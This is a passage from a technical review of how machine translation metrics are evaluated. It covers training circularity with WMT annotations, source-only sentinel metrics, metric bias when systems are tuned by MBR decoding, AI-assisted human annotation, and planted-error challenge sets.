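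| BERTScore | Similarity to the reference, no training on ratings | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| TER | Edits needed to reach the reference | 0.140 | 0.100 |

The MQM-trained version of COMET beat BLEU by 0.194 on WMT's texts but by only 0.036 on the biomedical texts. On the biomedical texts it also did worse than the version without MQM training, even though the annotators used MQM. Training on MQM was evidently not enough for the metric to keep its large lead over BLEU when the texts and annotators changed.

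Correlations from two data sets are not directly comparable, so Zouhar and colleagues measured each metric's lead over the average of BLEU, chrF and TER, assuming that these three work equally well on any kind of text. The lead of COMET's MQM version fell from 0.186 on WMT's texts to 0.081 on medical texts, while BERTScore's fell only from 0.074 to 0.059. The assumption is doubtful, because BLEU's correlation rose by 0.079 and TER's fell by 0.040. GEMBA also lost much of its lead, although, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody had trained its language model to predict WMT's scores. A large drop on medical texts can therefore have causes other than training on WMT's annotations.

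COMET and BERTScore both use the language model XLM-RoBERTa. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa further on medical text, which improved BERTScore but not COMET. Unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be COMET's main problem, and the remaining explanation is what COMET learned from the human scores.

Adding 1,000 biomedical judgments to COMET's training data raised its correlation on the biomedical test set from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that COMET's design can handle medical texts given suitable training data. But only two to four people annotated each language pair, so many of the judgments used for training and testing must have come from the same people. This gives the experiment the same circularity as the earlier training whose damage it was meant to repair. COMET may have learned either what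 makes a good medical translation or what a few linguists prefer.

Even before this extra training, a version of COMET had the highest correlation of any metric on the biomedical texts, so most of what it learned from WMT's annotators must have been useful elsewhere. Trained metrics do lose some of their advantage on these texts, though, and a buyer who translates medical documents may find that a trained metric's lead is much smaller on their own documents than in WMT's contests.

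*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports a similar pattern for informal texts. When translation systems received instructions about a text's audience and purpose, a language model judge preferred the results, while XCOMET, a trained metric, scored them lower. The two disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases on conversations and social media, but in only about 10% on more formal texts. However, chrF++, an untrained metric, also gave the new translations lower scores. The reference translations were rather formal, which could explain much of the disagreement without any learned bias, and the language model may also have been wrong.

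### Programs that see only part of the evidence

A trained metric could also agree with experts by using clues that have nothing to do with how good a translation is. Long sentences are harder to translate, so experts mark more errors in them on average. The metric can then give a long sentence a low score without checking whether the translation is correct.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, measured how much such clues help a metric. They trained control programs, called "sentinel" metrics, on WMT's human scores from 2017 to 2022. One sentinel takes only the source text as input, and another takes only the translation.

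The table gives segment-level Pearson correlations with the experts' scores on WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data. The first column pools all the translations, as WMT did in its official results that year. The second compares only translations of the same passage and averages the results.

| Program | All translations pooled | Same passage only |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 |
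| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 |

When all translations were pooled, a program that reads only the source passage, called a source-only sentinel, agreed with experts better than GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list the errors. When only translations of the same passage were compared, the sentinel could not rank them because it gives them all the same score. GEMBA-MQM then moved to the top, roughly level with XCOMET-Ensemble. Much of the trained metrics' apparent advantage had come from predicting which passages were difficult.

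Predicting difficulty can be useful. Translations of a hard passage probably are worse, and someone choosing which passages to send to a human editor could use that information. The fault is in scoring a good translation low because its source was hard, which Perrella and colleagues suspect happens. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although the annotators had rated many of those translations perfect or nearly so. A company that published only translations scoring above 0.9 would reject nearly all its long ones.

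They also found that XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with the experts (0.650). Noise in the expert scores could produce this pattern even if the metric were unbiased. If those scores had a reliability of 0.5, random errors would lower the sentinel's correlation with them to the observed 0.540, and its correlation with true quality would be 0.540/√0.5, or 0.76. A perfect metric would then also correlate at 0.76 with the sentinel. The treatment of long translations is better evidence of a real bias, because there one can compare the metric with what annotators wrote.

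WMT has since adopted the comparison within passages, which removes clues that depend only on the source. But the tie calibration it used from 2023 to 2025 fitted metrics to the test data in another way. The organizers chose each metric's tie threshold using the same human scores they then used to evaluate the metric. Perrella and colleagues showed that this favours metrics with finely graded scores. They added tiny random numbers to GEMBA-MQM's scores, which cannot make it more accurate. In a version of the test data without any human ties, this would have moved it from second-to-last place to second among the metrics they compared.

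### What a sentinel's score says about the standard

In the 2025 contest, the sentinel that reads only the translation scored 0.494 on single segments, and GPT-4.1, which also reads the source, scored 0.489. The segment measure penalized language models for scoring in round numbers, so this result does not make the sentinel the better judge. When Lavie and colleagues compared rankings of systems, the sentinel scored 0.572, far below GPT-4.1.

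The comparison with other trained metrics is more worrying. COMETKiwi-22, which reads both the source and the translation, scored 0.484 on segments and 0.526 on systems, below the sentinel on both. It had older training data, so this isn't a clean test of how it uses the source, but reading the source didn't help enough to make up for the older data.

The sentinel's score is also evidence about the standard. Guessing would have scored about 0.40 and the best metric scored 0.558, so the sentinel covered more than half of that distance without checking the meaning of any sentence. Part of its success is legitimate, since experts also judge fluency, and many mistranslations are visible in the translation alone. Someone who reads "The bench closes at 6 pm today" may suspect that "bench" should be "bank", but can't tell from the English that the German gave the time as 4 pm.

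A high sentinel score could therefore mean that few of the differences between the translations depended on errors like the wrong hour, in which case the test set needs other texts. It could also mean that the annotators missed such errors and mostly scored what they could see in the translation, in which case the test set needs better annotation. Experts could find out which explanation is right by taking a sample of the pairs that the sentinel got right and checking the translations closely against the source.

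The sentinel's rank also depends on the measure of agreement. On WMT's 2024 data, it ranked from 6th to 16th under the measures that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* compared. Organizers could use the sentinel's rank to choose between measures, since a good measure should rank it low. But its rank isn't enough on its own, because a measure can also rank the sentinel low by mostly ignoring fluency.

### Training without human labels

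If training on WMT's annotations gives a program an unfair advantage on WMT's later tests, a program without that training should do worse. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, compared two versions of an error-marking program based on the language model Qwen3-30B. One learned from the MQM annotations of 2020 to 2023, and the other from the same translations without the annotations.

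To train the second version, the researchers had the model produce 256 different lists of errors for each translation. They compared every list with all the others, using a form of F1 called SoftF1, and kept the one that agreed best with the rest. They trained the model to produce such consensus lists, then repeated the procedure with the improved model. The table compares the results with WMT's 2024 MQM annotations:

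| Training | Systems | Segments | Marked errors (F1) | Number of errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.396 | 32,500 |
| Human annotations | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.454 | 17,200 |
| The model's own consensus, two rounds | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 35,600 |

WMT's annotators had marked 24,500 errors. The version trained on its own consensus matched them better than the version trained on human annotations at ranking systems and marking errors, and about equally well on segments. The last row used a different training method from the row above it, and the researchers tried nine combinations of method and number of rounds. But after one round with the same method as the human-trained version, the self-trained version still scored higher on all three measures (0.851, 0.578 and 0.497).

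Training on human annotations raised the model's segment accuracy from 0.518 to 0.571, but the model gained just as much from its own consensus. This is evidence against a strong form of the circularity argument, because the improvement does not require knowledge of what WMT's annotators usually mark, and steadier output may be enough to produce it.

The error counts suggest the opposite. The human-trained version marked 30% fewer errors than the 2024 annotators, as one would expect if it had learned to overlook the errors that experts overlook. The self-trained version marked 45% more, and the extra marks could be false alarms or errors that the experts missed.

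Lyu and colleagues point out that they used SoftF1 both to select the training examples and as one of their test measures, which favours their method. The F1 in the table is a different but closely related measure. They also tested only one base model on one year's data. WMT annotations may still have influenced the model trained "without human labels", because the older annotations are public and Qwen's developers could have included them in its original training data.

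### Examples from different annotators

Developers can also show a language model a few annotated examples in its prompt, without further training. *Beyond Prompts*, whose authors are mostly at Yandex, compares examples from different annotators. It had GPT-5.2 mark errors in English–Russian translations and compared the results with annotations that professional translators made using RATE, the slower and more detailed protocol. A marked error counted as correct if it overlapped an expert's by at least one character.

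Without examples, F1 was 39.3. With examples from WMT's ESA annotations, which the team's experts had converted to RATE's categories, it fell to 37.0. With examples each annotated by a single RATE expert, it was 38.8. The team also had several experts annotate a small set of translations and discuss their disagreements. Two examples from this set, chosen to cover most error types and severities, raised F1 to 44.8.

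The authors conclude that the quality of the examples matters more than their number. That may be true, but the test cannot separate the effect of quality from the effect of similarity to the test annotations. The curated examples and the test annotations followed the same protocol, and the annotators apparently came from the same pool of 35 experts. A model that has been shown how a group annotates will usually match that group better, whether or not the group is right.

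Fortunately, the authors also tried their prompt on WMT's annotations in other languages. The table shows a short version of the prompt with and without the two curated English–Russian examples:

| Standard | F1 without | F1 with | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian, RATE | 34.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 26.5 | 42.4 |
| English–German, MQM | 38.9 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 41.5 |
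| Chinese–English, MQM | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 49.5 | 41.8 | 50.6 |
| Czech–German, ESA | 29.7 | 28.3 | 27.6 | 22.1 | 32.1 | 39.6 |
| English–Italian, ESA | 22.2 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 51.0 | 60.1 |
| English–Chinese, ESA | 20.4 | 18.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 49.9 | 61.5 |

The examples raised F1 by 11.5 points on the RATE data and by 0.3 and 2.3 points on the MQM data, but lowered it on all three ESA sets. These results are not perfectly comparable, because the English–Russian results come from GPT-5.2 and the others from the newer GPT-5.4. The language of the examples probably doesn't explain the difference between datasets, because for the two MQM pairs, examples in the matching languages did no better than the English–Russian ones.

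Recall rose under every standard, so the examples seem mainly to have taught the model to mark more errors. RATE's experts mark more than five errors per translation, and their annotations matched enough of the extra marks to keep precision steady. Precision fell under the other standards, most likely because WMT's annotators mark fewer errors. This difference could also explain why WMT's examples hurt performance on the RATE data. Even if every mark in those examples was correct, they may have taught the model to mark fewer errors than RATE's experts do.

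Separating quality from similarity would also require testing both sets of examples against WMT's annotations. If the curated examples did better there too, quality would be the better explanation. If each set did best against annotations from its own annotators, the experiment would mostly have measured imitation.

### The case for training on expert data

Developers of trained metrics can reply that every learned instrument has to be calibrated against something. Thermometer makers calibrate against a reference thermometer, and nobody calls the later readings circular. Human annotators need calibration too. The RATE annotators, for instance, discussed a set of marked examples before they started work. A metric that learned nothing from people would have no basis for scoring how much worse a wrong dose is than a misplaced comma.

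This is a good reason to train on expert data, but not to use similar data as the only test. One can check a thermometer against the melting point of ice, which does not depend on the reference thermometer. Translation has few such fixed points, so developers have to vary the test conditions instead. New texts can show whether a metric has learned clues from familiar ones. New annotators can show whether it has learned individual tastes, and a new annotation scheme can show whether it has learned the conventions of the old one.

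In 2025, WMT changed its texts, languages and main annotation scheme, and trained metrics such as COMET-22 and MetricX-25 fell behind chrF. One would expect this if some of their earlier lead had depended on familiar conditions, but too much changed at once to tell how much of the fall came from circularity. The contest also gives some protection against developers who know the standard too well. Markus Freitag and Daniel Deutsch co-wrote both *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* and the contest's findings, but the submission was blind, and chrF still beat their metric.

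Developers' own tests are weaker. Google's team selected MetricX-25 by its agreement with the 2024 MQM annotations, which follow the same scheme used in its training data. A new test set offers only temporary protection, since developers can use its annotations to train their next metrics. The training data for the 2025 version of the source-only sentinel already includes data from 2024.

Developers could run a more precise test on existing data. In the 2020 MQM annotations, three of six professionals judged each segment, so a developer can train a metric on the work of three of them and test it on new segments that members of both groups annotated. Suppose the metric has a correlation of 0.30 with the annotators it learned from and 0.25 with the others, while chrF, which is not trained, has 0.20 and 0.18. The chrF result suggests that roughly 0.02 of the metric's 0.05 difference arises because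 the first group's scores are easier to match. The remaining 0.03 would be a fair estimate of what the metric gained from learning individual annotators' habits. This test would not detect habits that all six professionals share. To find those, the developer would need annotations from people with different training.

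## Translation systems tuned to metrics and annotators helped by them

A metric can also lose its independence after it is finished because of how others use it. If developers use COMET to select their system's translations, the system's high COMET score partly reflects that selection. Expert annotation can lose its independence too, when annotators start from errors that a program has marked.

### How a metric chooses a translation

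Greedy decoding, a common way to generate translations, takes the most probable next word at every step and so produces a single translation. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a two-stage alternative that generates a pool of candidate translations, then ranks them with a quality metric and keeps the highest-ranked one.

In quality re-ranking, the metric reads the source text and scores each candidate directly. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can use metrics that need a reference translation, even though nobody has written one. The program compares each candidate with all the others, as if they were references, and outputs the candidate with the highest average score. Suppose a model produces four translations of *Die Bank schließt heute um 16 Uhr*, and a metric scores them against each other:

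| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The bank closes at 4 pm today | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| B. The bank shuts at 4 pm today | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| C. Today the bank closes at four | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| D. The bench closes at 6 pm today | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.40 |

Candidate A wins, and D comes last because the others do not resemble it. But MBR works much like a vote, so if most of the candidates contained "bench", it would probably choose one that did.

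Developers can also use a metric earlier, to pick training examples or as a reward that pushes the model towards translations the metric scores highly. All these uses can produce better translations. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters have consistently preferred the output of metric-based decoding to that of greedy decoding. However, it is difficult to measure how much better the translations are.

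### Why a metric overrates its own choices

A candidate translation can get the highest score in its pool because it is good or because the metric overrates it, and usually both are partly true. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a variance of 4 and the metric's errors, which are unrelated to quality, also have a variance of 4. If both are normally distributed and the winner scores 4 points above the pool's average, then on average only half of that lead, or 2 points, is real, because quality accounts for 4/(4 + 4) of the variance in scores.

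A second metric with unrelated errors would show the correct lead of 2 points on average. If half of the variance in its errors came from errors it shares with the first metric, it would instead show (4 + 2)/8 of the first metric's lead, or 3 points. Switching metrics therefore removes the bias only if the two metrics' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for metrics trained on the same WMT ratings.

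Training a model on a metric's scores can be riskier than using the metric to choose from a pool of translations, since the model can learn to make mistakes that the metric scores highly. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, who found that models optimized for BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, can produce absurd translations with high scores.

### Measuring the bias

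*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores for MBR translations with human ratings. When MetricX chose the translations, the average penalty it gave them fell by more than half, from 1.58 to 0.656. Compared with the human ratings, neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations that they or other neural metrics had chosen.

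As a remedy, Kovacs and colleagues chose translations with several metrics at once, and human raters preferred the results to those chosen with a single metric. This makes sense, because one metric's mistake is less likely to decide the choice when a candidate must score well on several. Mistakes that all the metrics share remain, however. The remedy also improves the translations but makes them harder to evaluate, since none of the metrics used to choose them can then provide an independent evaluation. Only one person rated each translation, so the data are more informative about averages than about single passages.

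Pombal and colleagues call the problem metric interference. They had Tower-v2, a language model specialized in translation, produce 20 candidates for each passage in WMT's 2023 data, and used different metrics to choose among them. For English–Chinese, the results were as follows (lower is better for MetricX):

| Translation chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
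| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Each metric's highest score went to the translations chosen with it. For English–Chinese, choosing translations with COMET or BLEURT raised that metric's score and slightly lowered the other's, so a developer could report either version as an improvement or a setback, depending on the metric. The two metrics agreed in the other three language directions, but this is weak confirmation because their scores have a correlation of 0.75 on single passages. Using language models as judges was no safer. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

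Using a metric to pick training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, either picked at random or ranked highest by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics scored all three of these models above the one trained on random examples.

The team compared two kinds of improvement passage by passage. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion one, COMET and chrF agreed in more than 70% of passages on whether the translation had become better or worse. When they kept the small model and added MBR with COMET, the two metrics agreed in about 63%, and in roughly a third of passages COMET's score rose while chrF's fell. Where chrF's score didn't change, COMET's rose by almost 2 points on average. MBR with BLEURT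 also inflated COMET's scores, though less.

chrF is a poor witness by itself, since it penalizes good paraphrases. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data and found the same distortion. This comparison was less clean, because it set a Tower system that used MBR with COMET against GPT-4, and the two differ in much more than decoding. WMT did not have people score the same Tower model with and without MBR, which would have isolated the effect.

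The 2024 contest also shows that the bias can distort a ranking. The Tower system came first in all 11 language pairs in WMT's automatic ranking, but not in the human one. The automatic ranking overrated Tower even though it used MetricX and a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, rather than the version of COMET used to choose Tower's translations.

### Can a tuned metric be corrected?

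Pombal and colleagues tried to correct COMET's scores instead of replacing COMET. Their method, MintAdjust, needs no human annotation. It learns to predict COMET's score from the scores of four other metrics, using translations that were not selected using COMET. It then predicts the score COMET would have given the Tower system's translations if the usual relationship between the metrics had held.

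They tested it on all the 2024 pairs of systems that included the Tower system, and separately on its pairs with three strong language models. The figures are soft pairwise accuracy:

| Judge | All pairs | Pairs with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

The correction made almost no difference overall (0.8278 against 0.8277) and helped a little among strong systems. Some variants did better, and the best reached 0.866, but Pombal and colleagues found it by comparing 18 combinations of training data and metrics on the test data.

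In the other rows, COMET scored the Tower system's translations slightly more accurately than MetricX did, even though COMET had been used to select them, so replacing a compromised metric with a related one would have gained nothing here. chrF should share few of COMET's mistakes, but it did far worse, probably because MBR with COMET moves translations away from the reference's wording and chrF then underrates them. An independent metric is also a poor replacement if it is inaccurate or biased in the opposite direction.

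### WMT's check without metric-tuned systems

In WMT's 2025 contest, the metrics had to judge many translation systems whose developers may have tuned them to metrics. Lavie and colleagues therefore recalculated the system-level results using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general language models and public translation services:

| Method | All systems | Selected systems |
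|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET-22's gap behind chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, and its gap behind GPT-4.1 halved to 0.070. Interference would produce this pattern, because developers often tune systems to COMET and related metrics, while hardly anyone still tunes to chrF.

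But the check can't establish that tuning caused the change, because it compares different groups of systems. The excluded systems may also have been smaller, more specialized or closer to each other in quality, any of which could make them harder to rank. Agreement fell by 0.090 for Command R7B, a small language model that systems are unlikely to have been tuned to. If changing the group of systems can shift agreement that much, it could also explain part of COMET's gain of about 0.06.

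The sentinel gained more from the exclusion than any other method, which is hard to explain because developers have little reason to tune to a program designed to be a bad metric. Tuning to COMET may have hurt it indirectly, since both were trained on WMT's ratings and may favor the same fluent phrasing. Or the excluded systems may have made more errors that only someone who reads the source can see.

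The selected group isn't a neutral test of language models either, because it probably includes translations by GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges and may favour its own style. To measure the effect of tuning alone, WMT would need human scores for tuned and untuned versions of the same systems.

Tuning to metrics can affect the expert standard by influencing which systems are annotated. WMT received entries from 36 teams in 2025 and could not annotate them all, so it used an automatic ranking to select about 18 systems per language pair. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that this ranking may favour systems that use MBR or re-ranking. The organizers had included GEMBA-ESA, which prompts a language model for a score, partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had already used it as a reward. For systems that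 were not selected, the automatic ranking was the final result.

The choice of metric strongly affected how some entries scored. In English to Egyptian Arabic, the 7-billion-parameter system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth. All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, while both language model judges scored Gemini higher. GPT-4.1, for example, gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. The ranking doesn't show whether tuning to the metrics caused this difference. Both systems went on to human evaluation, but a system that only the language model judges scored highly could have missed it.

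### Annotators who start from a program's marks

In ordinary ESA, annotators spend much of their time looking for errors. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had a program mark the errors first. They used GEMBA, which here prompted GPT-4 to list errors and tended to mark too many, on the theory that deleting a false mark is quicker than finding a missed error. Professional translators could delete, change or add marks, and then gave the overall score themselves. The texts were those of the original ESA study:

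| | Ordinary ESA | Assisted ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Correlation between an annotator's scores two months apart | 0.222 | 0.486 |

The saving in time per error overstates how much faster annotators worked. They were only about 10% faster, and the rest of the saving comes from counting errors that GEMBA had marked. An annotator who accepted everything without reading would show an even larger saving.

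Most of the additional errors are probably real. Experts working alone miss many errors, and 0.45 per segment is a very low count. At the segment level, the assisted scores also agreed more closely with WMT's separate MQM annotations than ordinary ESA scores did. If GEMBA had mainly added false errors, agreement with experts who hadn't seen its marks should have fallen.

The higher agreement between annotators is weaker evidence. Zouhar and colleagues point out that annotators gave the final scores without help, but while looking at GEMBA's marks. Two people who see the same marks will tend to give similar scores whether or not the marks are right.

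### Did the annotators trust the program too much?

Zouhar and colleagues checked for this. Annotators made as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not gradually stop checking. The researchers also repeated the original study's test with randomly replaced words, leaving the damage unmarked. Assisted annotators marked the damage in 71% of cases and unassisted annotators in 56%, but assisted annotators scored the damaged version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted annotators. After such a passage, assisted annotators became a little more suspicious, accepting 73% of GEMBA's marks in the next document, down from 84% in the one before.

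These checks rule out annotators who just click through. They are weaker evidence that annotators catch subtle errors, because a phrase like "the meeting squirrels are never" stands out with or without help. An annotator may notice it and still overlook a wrong tense that GEMBA also overlooked. The checks also don't test whether annotators delete false marks, and in the re-annotation study by Riley and colleagues, some experts left many planted false errors in place.

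A better test would use real errors. WMT's MQM experts had already annotated the same translations, so a researcher could take the errors they found that GEMBA missed and count how many the assisted and unassisted annotators each marked. If the assisted annotators marked fewer, GEMBA's marks would have drawn their attention away from the rest of the text.

The total number of marks is somewhat concerning. GEMBA marked 1.51 errors per segment, and the annotators ended with 1.63 after deleting some marks and adding others. When Riley and colleagues gave programs' marks to experts who had already annotated the documents themselves, the experts added about two new errors for every one already marked. The two studies used different programs and annotation schemes, but people who have read a text without help seem much more willing to add to a program's marks.

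The proposed budget saving has a similar weakness. GEMBA found no errors in 24% of segments, and annotators left 88% of those unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues therefore suggest giving such segments a perfect score without paying anyone to read them. On their data, this changed the order of only one pair of systems, so the saving is worthwhile for ranking systems. But the annotators knew that GEMBA had found nothing, so their agreement can't show that the segments were free of errors. A standard built this way would leave out any errors that GEMBA missed in those segments.

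### How a more complete standard can be less fair

Suppose a set of translations contains 100 errors. GEMBA finds 60 and misses the other 40. Unassisted experts find half of each group, 30 and 20. When shown GEMBA's marks, they confirm 57 of the 60 but find only 10 of the other 40, because they search less carefully. The assisted standard contains 67 errors instead of 50, so it is more complete.

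We can use both standards to judge two programs that each find 60 of the 100 errors. One is related to GEMBA and finds the same 60 errors as GEMBA. The other finds 60% of each group, independently of the experts. Against the unassisted standard, both have a recall of 60%. Against the assisted standard, the independent program still has a recall of 60%, but the program related to GEMBA has 57/67, or 85%. The assisted standard is better overall but much worse for comparing metrics.

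Zouhar and colleagues accept this danger and urge others not to use assisted annotation to evaluate metrics. They intend it only for ranking translation systems, where missing some errors does little harm if it affects all systems equally. They found possible bias even there, because both GEMBA and the assisted annotators ranked GPT-4's translations first, and GPT-4 had also produced the marks. Its translations may have been the best, but a model is also likely to miss the kinds of error it makes. Producing the marks with a different language model, or with two, would reduce this risk.

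### Keeping the judge separate

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that played a role in its training. Pombal and colleagues suggest that contest organizers go further and divide metrics into two groups, one for development and one for testing only. The groups need to differ in what their metrics were trained on, not just in the metrics' names. Separating COMET from BLEURT would offer little protection, and the Tower system's success in the 2024 automatic ranking suggests that separating COMET from MetricX would also offer little. Pombal and colleagues admit that a clean separation is rarely possible.

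A claim that a system tuned to a metric is better therefore needs new annotation by experts who don't see any program's error marks and don't know which system produced each translation. The most informative design would have them judge the same system with and without the metric's influence. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects metric scores with a few expert annotations, can keep the cost down. It works even with the metric that the developers tuned to, though it would probably save less annotation than usual.

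Disclosure would make both problems easier to detect. Lavie and colleagues had to judge which systems were unlikely to have been tuned to metrics. Developers could have told them which metrics were used and at what stage. Organizers who use assisted annotation can publish the program's original marks beside the final ones, so others can exclude related metrics or look separately at the errors people added. They should also name any program that selected the reference translations, as happened for many language pairs in WMT's 2026 contest.

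Organizers will miss some assistance unless they look for it. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues that found up to 46% of annotators had used language models for a summarization task. An organizer who only asks for unassisted work may get a standard that a language model helped write, with no record of which model.

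## Test sets in which the errors were planted

Researchers can also test metrics on errors they have inserted themselves. They take a good translation, damage it in a known way, and check whether the metric gives the damaged version a lower score. Suppose the good translation is "The bank closes at 4 pm today because the manager is ill", and a researcher changes the 4 to a 6. The second version is worse, even if an annotator would have overlooked the change. The right answer comes from the construction, so annotators' noise matters far less, and a metric can't pass just by having learned their habits. (The false marks that Riley and colleagues planted tested annotators, not metrics.)

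The usual measure is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the undamaged version higher. Random guessing gets half of them right. If the planted errors are all like the wrong hour, a program that never reads the source also gets half right, because both versions are equally good English. A test set of such pairs can therefore show whether a metric compares the translation with its source, which the sentinel's scores in WMT's contests left in doubt.

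Researchers can also change something that shouldn't matter and check that the score stays the same, or plant several errors and check that the score falls further with each one.

### The challenge sets of 2025

Four teams built challenge sets for WMT's 2025 contest. Metric developers scored the examples, and each team then analysed the scores on its own set. Lavie and colleagues describe all four:

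| Set | Contents | Language pairs | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDrift | Translations that begin correctly and drift into unrelated text | 3 | 3,326 |
| GAMBIT+ | Pairs of translations that differ only in grammatical gender | 33 | 289,443 |
| MSLC25 | Output of half-trained systems, empty texts, text in the wrong language | 2 | 369 |
| SSA-MTE | Ordinary machine translations involving African languages, scored by people | 11 | 12,768 |

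CoDrift is closest to the basic design. A language model wrote several fluent but irrelevant continuations for each sentence, and the team varied their length and how far they strayed from the topic. Metrics that work without a reference translation, such as COMETKiwi and MetricX, often gave these texts high scores. Lavie and colleagues give no failure rates, so their result doesn't show how common this weakness is. Google trained MetricX-25 partly on fluent sentences unrelated to the source, but a translation that starts correctly and then drifts may be harder to detect.

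GAMBIT+ tests whether metrics give the same score to masculine and feminine versions of a translation. Its source texts, in English, Turkish or Finnish, mention a person's occupation but not their gender. The 11 target languages, which include Arabic, Spanish and Russian, require a gender, so the team produced two equally correct versions of every translation, one masculine and one feminine. The scores for the two versions differed significantly for every metric analysed, but with so many examples even a trivial difference would be significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. After the team normalized the scores, the gap averaged over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for Polycand-2 and related metrics. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

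Some of these differences may come from how the metrics produce their scores. UvA-MT measures the probability a language model assigns to the translation, so it will probably give higher scores to whichever gender is more common for a job in the model's training text. RankedCOMET converts COMET-22's scores into ranks within each language pair, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) found in *Watching the Watchers* that reference-free metrics made more mistakes on feminine forms than on masculine ones, even when the context made clear which gender was correct. Developers who use such a metric to filter training data or choose between candidate translations can pass this bias on to their systems.

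### Nonsense, silence and the wrong language

WMT's contests mostly test metrics on good systems, but people also use metrics on bad ones. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) therefore used six versions of a Japanese–Chinese system saved at different points in its training. The earliest produced repetitive nonsense and the latest produced mediocre translations, so the researchers knew the correct ranking without a full human evaluation. One of them, who is fluent in Chinese, checked a sample.

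COMETKiwi-22, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT had trouble ordering the worst versions. UvA-MT scored the nonsense about as high as the translations by WMT's competing systems. This may be because UvA-MT is based on probability, and repetition is easy to predict.

Some metrics also failed on empty translations. MetricX-25 gave them middling scores, and mr7.2.1, which prompts a language model to score seven aspects of a translation before giving an overall score, rated a few empty translations in the top half of its range.

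For another test, Knowles and colleagues took 18 Japanese passages that should have been translated into Chinese and compared an English version with one that mixed English and Chinese. COMETKiwi-22 and UvA-MT preferred the English version 17 times and MetricX-25 preferred it 16 times, while mr7.2.1 never did. The sample is small, but a metric choosing at random would prefer the English version at least 17 times only about once in 14,000 tries. A bigger limitation is that all 18 passages come from one language pair. The right answer is also less certain here than when the error is a wrong hour. Knowles and colleagues leave open how a metric should score mixed text, though it is hard to defend preferring a version with no Chinese when the translation should be in Chinese.

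Polycand-2 may also be biased toward American spelling. Given 20 pairs of English translations that differed only in spelling, it scored the American version higher 16 times. COMETKiwi-22 scored each variety higher nine times and tied twice. Specifying which variety was wanted made no difference.

### African languages

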